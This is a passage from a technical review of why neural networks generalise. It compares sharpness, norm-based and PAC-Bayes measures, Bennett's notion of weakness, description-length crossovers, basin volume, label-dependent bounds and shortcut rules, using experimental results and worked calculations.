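The failure on transformers may also be due to how researchers measure sharpness. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that many changes to a transformer's weights leave its function the same, beyond the simple rescalings that adaptive sharpness takes into account. They measure sharpness along geodesics, the curved equivalents of straight lines in a space that accounts for these changes, and report strong correlations with generalisation for transformers on both text and images. A better definition of sharpness can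 therefore recover a correlation, but it is less clear that the correlation for one fixed definition would keep the same sign across training recipes and datasets.

### One network, three datasets

Zhang and Louis trained the same network, a ResNet-50, with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using training sets of many sizes. Most of these studies leave out this comparison. Test error is clearly lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it falls fastest on MNIST as the training set grows.

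They compared these curves with a PAC-Bayes measure that earlier comparisons had rated among the most reliable:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 10\right)}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, σ is the size of the noise added to them, and δ is the failure probability. The measure took nearly identical values on all three datasets. Switching from the Adam optimiser to stochastic gradient descent with momentum raised all the values slightly, but the measure still did not distinguish the datasets.

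The formula suggests why, since for a given n the dataset can affect C only through the ratio of ‖w‖ to σ. This ratio must have been almost the same whether the network had learned to recognise digits or photographs of animals and vehicles. The measure fell as n grew, as test error does, but the n in the formula makes it fall even if the ratio stays constant. This may also be why most measures in Dziugaite and colleagues' study predicted the effect of training-set size so well.

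The marginal-likelihood bound, which depends on the probability that a random network fits the training labels, did much better. It put the three datasets in the right order, lay close to the test-error curves, and had roughly the right slopes. However, Zhang and Louis computed this bound on two-class versions of the datasets, so the comparison is not exact.

Ordering these three datasets is also an easy test, since a random guess would succeed one time in six and almost any classifier makes more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound could in effect measure how well a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide version of the network, does on the data. It may therefore predict one classifier's error largely from another's. For these reasons, the failure of the weight-based measure is more informative than the success of the bound.

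Some weight-based measures can rank networks trained on one dataset by how well they generalise, at least for certain settings, but they do not distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. The marginal-likelihood bound can tell easy datasets from hard ones, but it is poor at ranking networks trained on the same dataset.

### Label noise

Researchers can also make a dataset harder by replacing some of its labels with random ones. Jiang and colleagues avoided this because they argued that it changes the data artificially and can produce misleading correlations. Andriushchenko and colleagues also left it out, because changing the labels changes the loss surface. Zhang and Louis regard it as a basic requirement. They disagree because they are asking different questions. Someone choosing between training recipes will never face a deliberately corrupted dataset, but an account of why networks generalise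 has to explain the difference between true and random labels, which first raised the question.

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, with more and more of the labels corrupted. Test error rose throughout, and the marginal-likelihood bound rose smoothly with it. The weight-based PAC-Bayes measure did something different under each training recipe:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Value of the measure as label noise increases |
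|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.01 | rises steadily from about 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Adam | 0.001 | stays around 8, in a shallow U shape |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | stays around 12 to 13 |

These values correspond to very long descriptions. The quantity ‖w‖²/4σ² is half the divergence from the prior, so a value of 3.6 with 10,000 examples corresponds to about 370,000 bits, or 37 bits per label, whereas listing the labels takes at most 3.32 bits each. Even in the best case, where the measure rises with noise, the length goes from 37 to about 64 bits per label, an increase roughly eight times what random labels could add under an efficient code. With gradient descent it is above 400 bits per label throughout. Nearly all of this length describes details of the weights unrelated to the labels, so it is not surprising that corrupting the labels has little visible effect.

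Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of a two-class version of MNIST, much as Lotfi and colleagues had done with CIFAR-10. They applied either the same shuffle to every image, which preserves the information, or an independent random shuffle to each image, which destroys it.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | about 3% | 14.2% |
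| Fully connected | one fixed shuffle | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | one fixed shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

When the same shuffle is applied to the pixels of every image, the bound correctly stays the same for the fully connected network and rises for the convolutional one, which relies on neighbouring pixels. This is a better test than ordering three datasets, because the change in the bound depends on how well the architecture suits the data.

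### A different learning rate reverses the trend

The path norm is one of the strongest norm-based measures. It is computed by squaring every weight in the network, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs, dividing by the number of training examples, and taking the square root. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network doesn't change it. In the two-weight network, for example, the sum is w₁²w₂², which equals 1 at every minimum.

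The path norm still behaves erratically when the learning rate changes. In the label-noise experiment with gradient descent and momentum, Zhang and Louis found that at a learning rate of 0.001 the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as they corrupted more labels. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as they corrupted more labels. With Adam, changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also reversed the trend. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could conclude that harder data lead to larger path norms or to smaller ones, depending on the learning rate.

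The same thing happened when the amount of uncorrupted Fashion-MNIST data varied. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm fluctuated around 0.1 as the training set grew. At a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. Test error barely differed between the two learning rates.

The path norm also kept changing after the network reached 100% training accuracy. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the network got there after about 114 passes through the data, and its path norm continued to rise. With gradient descent and momentum at the same learning rate, it took about 27 passes, and the path norm then slowly declined.

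Zhang and Louis measured this instability across two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Between networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, the path norm typically differed by a factor of about 2.9, the PAC-Bayes measure by about 1.7, and a version of the PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight by only about 1.09. The product of the layers' spectral norms typically differed by a factor of around 10²⁸. The number of weights did not vary at all, but it is useless as a predictor, so a measure can be stable without predicting generalisation.

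When a measure changes with the optimiser, it may be correctly reflecting a change in the function the network learns, since two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes. An experiment by Zhang and Louis rules this out in one case. Some networks contain normalisation layers that make their outputs independent of the overall scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight-decay schedule gives exactly the same function at every step as training with a fixed learning rate, but with larger and larger weights. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST this way, the PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while test error hardly changed.

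### Weakness instead of simplicity

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) responds to these failures by proposing that simplicity does not cause generalisation, and offers weakness as the alternative. A vocabulary is a set of facts that a learner can express, and a statement is any set of those facts that can all be true together. A completion of a statement is the same statement with zero or more compatible facts added. The weakness of a statement is the number of its completions, whereas its simplicity depends on how few facts it contains.

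Suppose the vocabulary has five facts about a day: it is warm, it is sunny, it is windy, it is a weekend, and it is a cold, grey, still Monday. The fifth excludes all the others. The statement "it is a cold, grey, still Monday" contains one fact and has only itself as a completion, so its weakness is 1. The statement "it is warm and sunny" contains two facts. It can stand alone or be extended with wind, the weekend or both, so its weakness is 4. Simplicity favours the Monday and weakness favours the warm, sunny day. (If all the facts were compatible, the two would always agree, because every fact left out would double the number of completions.)

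Bennett proves that choosing the weakest statement that fits the examples gives the best chance of generalising, and explains the success of simplicity as a side effect. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, every behaviour could be stated as a single fact, so all behaviours would be equally simple. Real learners have limited vocabularies. If evolution or design has adapted those vocabularies to a wide range of goals, weak statements tend to have short forms, so simplicity correlates with generalisation.

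The proof assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely, so a less restrictive, or weaker, rule is correct for more of them. Image classification tasks are not drawn at random from that set, so experiments are needed to find out whether weakness predicts test error on photographs.

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett applies weakness to neural networks, defining it as the volume of completions compatible with the function a network has learned, in the learner's own "embodied language". Weakness depends on what the network does, not on its weights, so reparameterisation cannot change it. Bennett compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training. On MNIST, the rank correlation with generalisation was +0.374 for weakness (p = 0.00012) and −0.226 for sharpness, while simplicity was not predictive (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation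 for weakness was +0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive. Bennett concludes that flat minima "were never the answer", and that the value of simplicity depends on the dataset while weakness is invariant.

These networks differ only by chance, so the results avoid the confounding by training settings that affects the larger studies. But they don't support strong conclusions, because a rank correlation of 0.374 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the networks' ranks (0.374 squared). With 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.53.

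The result for sharpness also looks more favourable to flatness than Bennett suggests. If the correlations are with test performance, as the positive sign for weakness implies, then −0.226 means that flatter networks generalised better, as the flat-minima account predicts. This correlation is smaller in magnitude than the one for weakness.

Likewise, a p-value of 0.848 does not show that simplicity is irrelevant. With 100 networks, it corresponds to a correlation of magnitude about 0.02, with an interval extending roughly 0.2 either way. The test also used only one measure of simplicity, and different measures give very different results.

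Two datasets are too few to show that weakness is invariant, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are unusually alike, with the same image size, number of classes and number of examples. The PAC-Bayes measure would also have seemed dependable if tested only on the effect of training-set size. A fairer test would include CIFAR-10, label noise and several architectures.

Weakness, like simplicity, is relative to a language. In the weather example, if "windy" and "weekend" are not in the vocabulary, the warm, sunny day has only itself as a completion, and its weakness falls from 4 to 1. Bennett's definition removes the dependence on the weights, but it still depends on the choice of vocabulary, as MDL depends on the choice of code. The marginal likelihood has the same limitation, since it depends on the distribution of the weights.

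Bennett's other argument concerns the effect of batch size on generalisation, which researchers have often explained by flatness. On MNIST, Bennett found that this effect shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. Bennett argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause.

However, an Occam bound also suggests that the effect should shrink with more data. In the zero-error bound, the limit on test error is 0.69 times the description length in bits divided by the number of training examples. If one network's description is 46 bits longer than another's, its limit is 1.6 percentage points higher with 2,000 examples but only 0.05 points higher with 60,000. The actual difference in error may not match these figures, because the bound only sets a limit. But 0.05% of MNIST's 10,000 test images is five images and 0.02%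 is two, too small a difference to tell the two accounts apart. More generally, any bias in training towards some of the functions that fit the data matters less as the data rule out more of them, whether the bias is towards weak functions or simple ones.

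## How the size and structure of the data change what simplicity predicts

The weight-based measure that Zhang and Louis tested took nearly the same values on an easy dataset as on a hard one. Description length can in principle reflect such differences better, because the shortest description of a dataset depends on how many examples it has and how their labels relate to the inputs. A short rule that makes some mistakes may be the best choice for a thousand examples but a poor one for a million.

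### When more data favours a longer rule

Suppose that a rule takes L bits to describe, and that sending each label with its help takes Δ bits more than the best possible predictor would need. For m training examples, the rule's total cost is

$$L + m\,\Delta$$

plus an amount that is the same for every rule. Here are the costs of three invented rules, with the lowest in each row in italics.

| Examples | L = 100, Δ = 0.2 | L = 1,100, Δ = 0.05 | L = 20,000, Δ = 0 |
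|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | *300* | 1,150 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | *1,600* | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | *6,100* | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,100 | *20,000* |

The 100-bit rule is cheapest up to about 6,667 examples, where 100 + 0.2m equals 1,100 + 0.05m. The 1,100-bit rule is then cheapest up to 378,000 examples. (If the labels are noise-free and there are two classes, a plain list of the labels beats all three rules below 125 examples, so with very little data memorising is the shortest description.)

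Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch rules at the dataset sizes this arithmetic predicts. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. Each image carried three clues: the digit's shape, its colour (red or green) and a watermark, a 32-pixel pattern in the last column. The images came from two environments with opposite colour codes, so red meant a low digit in one and a high digit in the other. Each environment had its own bank of watermarks, so a network that had memorised them could work out the environment and then read the label from the colour.

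One scenario had no informative watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from the same environment. Colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits per label to send. Shape always gave the right label but was harder to learn. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when it has few examples and on shape when it has many.

In the other scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Watermark and colour together determined every label, including the flipped ones, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. The theory predicts that the network will rely on shape first and on the watermark later.

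To estimate the length of each rule, Marty and colleagues shuffled every clue except one, trained networks on increasing numbers of these images, and computed the prequential regret. They estimated the code length of the labels from the loss on test images. To find out which clue a network used, they shuffled one clue at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They then varied the label noise, the balance of environments and the number of watermarks (from 1 to 100 in each bank). The predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976.

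This is strong evidence for the crossover account, although both numbers come from the same small fully connected networks on the same kind of image. The result shows that how quickly a network learns each clue alone predicts which one it will use when several are present, but not that any measure of simplicity defined independently of training would predict this. The theory also assumes that a network uses one clue at a time and switches suddenly to the next, whereas the real networks switched gradually and used both clues near the switching point.

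More data helps in the first scenario but can do harm in the second. Networks that rely on shape will still work on images from a new environment, while those that rely on watermarks will not. Marty and colleagues conclude that a limited dataset can sometimes keep a network from learning complicated but unreliable clues.

A learner with a mild preference for simplicity can switch from a small model to a larger one as the data grows. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed this by combining two image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, does well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but poorly on ImageNet, and the much larger transformer ViT-B/16 does the reverse. They averaged the two networks' outputs, with a weight c on the transformer, and added a penalty proportional to c². The combination matched the better network on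 both small and large datasets, because the penalty kept c small when there was little data and the improvement in fit outweighed the penalty when there was a lot.

### Sharp minima that more data makes easier to find

The crossover argument treats each rule as a separate candidate. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured how much room each weight setting that fits a training set takes up, and found a similar change among these settings.

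Their measure, basin volume, is the size of the region around a trained network's weights in which the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. They chose 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and moved the weights along each until the loss crossed the threshold. If r is the distance moved in one direction and the network has n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. With 10,000 weights, going 1% further in every direction therefore makes the volume about 10⁴³ times larger. By the bits-back argument, a larger volume corresponds roughly to a shorter description.

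Fan and colleagues trained one network on a small part of a dataset and another on all of it, then measured the volume of each solution using only the small part, which both networks fit. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained on the small part always had the larger volume, although it was far less accurate on the test set. Accurate solutions therefore exist even with only 60 training images, but they are sharp, and training on those images doesn't find them. Adding the remaining images shrinks the volumes of the flat, inaccurate solutions until the accurate one has the largest volume.

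Sharpness alone does not make a network generalise well. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples instead of correct ones, the networks were even sharper and generalised badly. The wrongly labelled examples shrank the volume even when they amounted to only about 3% of the original training set, and they shrank it more than the same number of correct ones did. A training method that looked for sharp minima would therefore mostly find minima that generalise badly.

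On image datasets, the greatest distance r followed a power law in the number of examples over three orders of magnitude. The last column below is calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | Shrinkage of r with 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 3.6 times |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 1.8 times |
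| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 88.2% | 13 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 10 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 5 times |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more accurate architecture shrinks less. This pattern is less reliable across datasets, as with many of the measures in the last section. Shrinkage is smallest on MNIST, the easiest dataset, but it is larger on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though Fashion-MNIST is much easier.

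Training did not always find the largest basin. On a toy problem with two interleaved spirals and on arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had larger volumes than the network that training found. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together take up more volume than one large one. This is plausible, but they did not count the basins.

The arithmetic task also shows that flatness and description length are different properties. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose greatly and the volume shrank steadily. They cite compression experiments in which the complexity of such networks falls over the same period. Networks can therefore become sharper and simpler at once, if the simple rule they learn needs precise weights. In their argument, Hochreiter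 and Schmidhuber count the digits each weight needs, which leaves out any pattern that the weights share.

### Data from short programs

The Occam bound requires a short classifier that fits the data, but its proof doesn't guarantee that one exists. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) guarantee that one does by assuming that a short program produced the labels. Their programs work with whole numbers and can use loops, simple conditions, addition, subtraction, comparison and multiplication by a constant.

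In the first of the proof's three steps, Chatterjee and Sudijono translate any such program into a ReLU network that gives the same answers. A loop becomes a block of identical layers, which their encoding of networks records once, along with the number of repetitions. If the program has S statements and V variables and never handles a number above B, the network's description length is at most a constant times S³V² log₂ B.

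The code uses a fixed set of symbols, so the number of networks with descriptions up to a given length grows at most exponentially with that length.

Finally, they consider the shortest network that fits all m training examples. Its description cannot be longer than that of the translated program, which also fits them. Any two networks that disagree on a share ε of inputs have a chance of at most (1−ε)^m of agreeing on the whole training set. There are few enough short networks that, with enough examples, this probably doesn't happen for any pair. The shortest network therefore agrees with the program on nearly all new inputs, and its average error is at most

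$$\frac{C\,S^3V^2\ln B}{m}$$

for some constant C.

The main example is recognising prime numbers. Suppose someone picks m numbers at random between 1 and N and marks each as prime or not. A program can do the marking by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 upwards and checking whether any product equals the input. It needs 11 statements, 9 variables and no number above N². The network with the shortest description that fits the marked examples has an average error proportional to (ln N)/m, even though it wasn't designed to look for factors. But only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 1/ln N of the time. To beat it, m must be much larger than (ln N)².

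For a program with 11 statements and 9 variables, S³V² is 107,811. For numbers up to a million, S³V² ln B is about 3 million, so even if C were 1, the guarantee would require more examples than there are numbers in that range. For numbers up to a trillion, it is about 6 million, a tiny fraction of the range. The theorem is informative only when the range of inputs is very large relative to the size of the program.

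Chatterjee and Sudijono also allow for wrong labels. If a share ρ of the training labels is wrong, a network can still fit them all by adding a list of exceptions to the program, and each exception takes a limited number of symbols. The shortest network that fits every label may be less accurate than the original program, but its error is at most proportional to ρ, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. This is called tempered overfitting, because the network does worse than the best possible but better than guessing.

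The theorem is about the shortest network, and Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to find it except trying every possibility. It doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent, and the failed attempts by Hinton and van Camp and by Shaw and colleagues to minimise description length directly suggest that the difference between these networks and the shortest one matters.

### How compressible real labels are

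Researchers can check whether the labels of photographs and tables of data compress, even though the data do not come with a program that produced those labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this with the compression method of Lotfi and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on tables from a public collection of classification tasks, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then added up the bits needed for the compressed weights, the program that rebuilds the network and the corrections to its predictions. For most of the tables and both image datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels.

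A short classifier can almost never predict random labels much better than guessing, as Goldblum and colleagues prove in their version of the no-free-lunch theorem. For random labels in ten classes, guessing gives an average loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per label, and a classifier can lower this only by about its description length divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 labels, a 10,000-bit classifier would have a loss of at least 3.1 bits per label. The usual no-free-lunch theorem is the result that no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. It gives equal weight to every possible set of labels, nearly all of which are incompressible, so it has little bearing on the datasets people use.

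The same networks can compress labels from quite different sources. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and flight delays, turned them into images by making each column a pixel, and gave them to a small convolutional network. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's preference for local patterns didn't help. It still compressed the labels, and the resulting Occam bounds came close to its test error.

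They found a similar preference in language models. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences of symbols far more often than complicated ones. The trained model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for them became longer. (One of the simple formulas, (2+i)×i, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on.)

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share much of their structure and that networks share a preference for that structure. They give convincing evidence that both datasets and networks lean towards short descriptions, but weaker evidence that networks have the best preference for each task, since a bound can lie close to the test error even when that error is high. Teney and colleagues found that standard ReLU networks are poorly suited to tabular data. This is compatible with Goldblum's results, because a network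 may compress the labels of a table and still do worse than a method with a different bias. In the experiments with Boolean functions, the networks also did worse than guessing on a small parity task, even though parity can be computed in one line of code.

Selection also partly explains why labels in public datasets are compressible. People tend to keep and share datasets on which some method works, so a public collection provides little evidence about the tasks that people tried and abandoned.

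### Why the labels must enter the measure

The random-label experiment ruled out the standard capacity measures, which ignore the labels. *Same Model, Same Optimizer* (Gonon, 2026) reaches a more general conclusion from a minimal example. Each input is a number between −1 and 1, and its correct label is its sign. Gonon replaces a share p of the training and test labels with coin flips. No classifier can then have an expected test error below p/2, so a network that fits all its training labels has a generalisation gap of at least p/2. Gonon's network, which had 1,024 hidden units and 32 training examples, was large enough to fit the labels at every value of p.

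Suppose a model and optimiser can fit arbitrary labels, and a bound on the true error adds to the training error a complexity term that ignores the labels. At p = 1, where the labels are random, the training error is zero and the true error is one half, so the complexity term must be at least one half. The term is the same at p = 0, where the labels are clean, so the bound cannot guarantee an error below 50% there either. This holds for every complexity measure that ignores the labels.

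Bounds that use the labels can still fail to explain generalisation. Many bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every function in some class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) constructs examples, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, where gradient descent reaches low true error but uniform convergence provably fails to explain why. The decision boundaries of these classifiers are simple overall but complicated at very small scales, and this small-scale complexity is enough to make the guarantee useless.

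Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a broader limit on estimating true error from the training set and the learned function. They ask whether any such estimate can be accurate for every learning method and every source of data, and call a bound with this property uniformly tight.

Suppose a network has perfectly learned the labels of 500 photographs from a collection of 1,000, where each photograph has one of two possible labels. If its answers are also right for the other 500, its error over the whole collection is zero. If coin flips decided those labels, it gets about 250 of them wrong, an error of 25%. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any error estimate based only on them is also the same, and must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one case. Gastpar and colleagues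 prove that if a class of functions can fit any labels on twice as many points as there are training examples, every such estimate is off by about this much for roughly half of all combinations of learning method and data source.

The Occam bound is an estimate of this kind, and the two theorems are consistent. If the network has a very short description, the coin-flip case is extremely unlikely, because so few functions have short descriptions that one is unlikely to fit 500 random labels. Gastpar and colleagues count all possible labellings equally, and nearly all of them have no short description. For those labellings, the Occam bound is large even when the network happens to be right. A simplicity-based bound can therefore be tight only for tasks whose labels compress, so the explanation depends on the evidence that real labels do.

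Knowing the learning method can help only a little in predicting its error. Gastpar and colleagues describe a family of rules for sorting inputs into 11 classes, in which any two different rules agree on exactly one input in 11. A learner that picks a rule from this family is therefore either always right or wrong on 91% of inputs. They consider learners that prefer a particular part of the family whenever it fits the data, and so do well if the true rule lies in that part. Even someone who knows exactly how such a learner works can estimate its error to within 45 percentage points no more than about 60% of the time. Guessing 0% or 91% at random would succeed half the time.

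Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state either the data sources on which it is tight or an assumption about the learning method. They accept that others may see no need for uniform tightness, since anyone can check how tight a bound is on a given trained network. A guarantee for one network doesn't require uniform tightness, but a measure meant to predict generalisation across datasets without adjustment comes close to requiring it.

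### Flat solutions and the shape of the inputs

The inputs, as well as the labels, affect what a simplicity measure predicts, and flatness is the clearest case. Wen and colleagues used strings of 30 entries, each +1 or −1, and labelled each string with the product of its first two entries. With 100 training examples, a two-layer ReLU network trained to find flat minima learned the task perfectly, provided its hidden units had no adjustable thresholds. Wen and colleagues prove that in this case all the flattest networks that fit the data generalise once the number of examples is slightly more than proportional to the length of the strings.

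With thresholds, this is no longer true. Each training example is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a plane can cut off any corner from all the others, so a network can use one hidden unit per training example that responds only to that example. This network fits the training set but outputs zero for every other input, so it is wrong on nearly all of the billion possible strings. Both it and a network that solves the task perfectly with four active units have the lowest sharpness possible for a network that fits the training set.

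Description length easily distinguishes these networks. A description of the perfect one only has to specify which two of the 30 entries matter, plus a few fixed details, while a description of the memorising one must include something about each of the 100 examples. This favours measuring bits instead of flatness, at least when a suitable code is available.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, explain why the position of the inputs matters. Gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, so it can't settle there. But a hidden unit that responds to only a small share of the training examples adds little curvature, so this limit barely restrains it. Liang and colleagues call data easy to shatter if planes can cut it into many small pieces. A network can memorise each piece of such data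 separately while the curvature stays low.

Points on the surface of a sphere are the extreme case. Liang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can fit any labels on them, including pure noise, while staying within the limit for ordinary learning rates. Data near a few low-dimensional planes are much harder to divide up. If the planes have k dimensions, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks with the number of examples m as m^(−1/(2k+4)), however many dimensions the surrounding space has. Even for data on lines (k = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

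Experiments with noisy labels in 50 dimensions tested the prediction. When the data lay on a sphere, the network memorised the noise, and its squared error against the true function at the training points was 1.02, about equal to the variance of the noise. When the data lay on a set of 20 lines, the error was only 0.07. Most hidden units responded to less than 10% of the sphere data, while many responded to between 10% and 40% of the line data. In another test, a network quickly fitted noisy labels on 30,000 random inputs, but resisted fitting them on 30,000 MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps.

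These results cover only two-layer networks, and Liang and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how easily real photographs shatter. But the results suggest why the same flatness can predict different generalisation on different datasets. Flatness constrains a network only to the extent that memorising the inputs requires high curvature.

### Short rules that fail on new kinds of data

Every guarantee so far assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Without that assumption, preferring short descriptions can lead to the wrong rule. In their study of recursive language models, Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits every training example and has a shorter description than the intended rule. A learner that minimises description length therefore chooses the shortcut over the intended rule.

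In one of their examples, the network must accept strings of some number of zeros followed by equally many ones. If the training set contains all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and listing these two may be shorter than describing the general rule. However, the list wrongly rejects every longer string of this form. In another example, the task is to decide whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In all the negative training cases the points are on separate rings, so checking whether they are connected fits the training data. This rule gives the wrong answer for two neighbouring points on the same ring.

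In the crossover argument, a longer training string adds an item to the list of accepted strings, while the general rule stays the same length, so the general rule eventually becomes shorter than the list. But more examples don't help if the shortcut is right on all of them. Both rules then have zero excess code length per label, so the difference in their lengths never changes. The networks that relied on the handwritten digit and ignored the photograph of a car or truck beside it were in this position, and needed examples in which the two clues disagreed.

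Yang and colleagues prove when such a failure is unavoidable in multi-step calculations. The correct answer at each step depends only on the current subproblem, but an ordinary language model reads the whole record of the calculation. Suppose it has learned a rule that fits the training records and is shorter than any rule that fits them using the subproblem alone. If this rule's answers depended only on the subproblem, it would itself be one of those rules, and so could not be shorter than all of them. The model must therefore get at least one subproblem in the training data right within the record and wrong when the surrounding text changes.

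In the other direction, they prove that if a rule fits the training data and depends only on the relevant part of the input, it will be right on any new input whose relevant part appeared in training, even if the surrounding text is unfamiliar.

They compared a model that reads the whole record with one that sees only the subproblem, using calculations with single-digit answers and training records of up to 595 symbols.

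| Length of test record, relative to the training limit | Sees only the subproblem | Reads the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The two models did equally well within the training range, as the ordinary Occam bound would suggest, because reading the whole record makes the correct rule only slightly longer to describe. Beyond that range, the model that read the whole record soon did no better than guessing one of ten digits at random. The other model's accuracy fell only on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training and the guarantee no longer applied.

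The guarantee depends on someone knowing which part of the input matters. A programmer can mark where each subproblem in a calculation begins and ends, but a photograph of a bird on water has no such markings. The shortest rule that fits the data may be based on the water.
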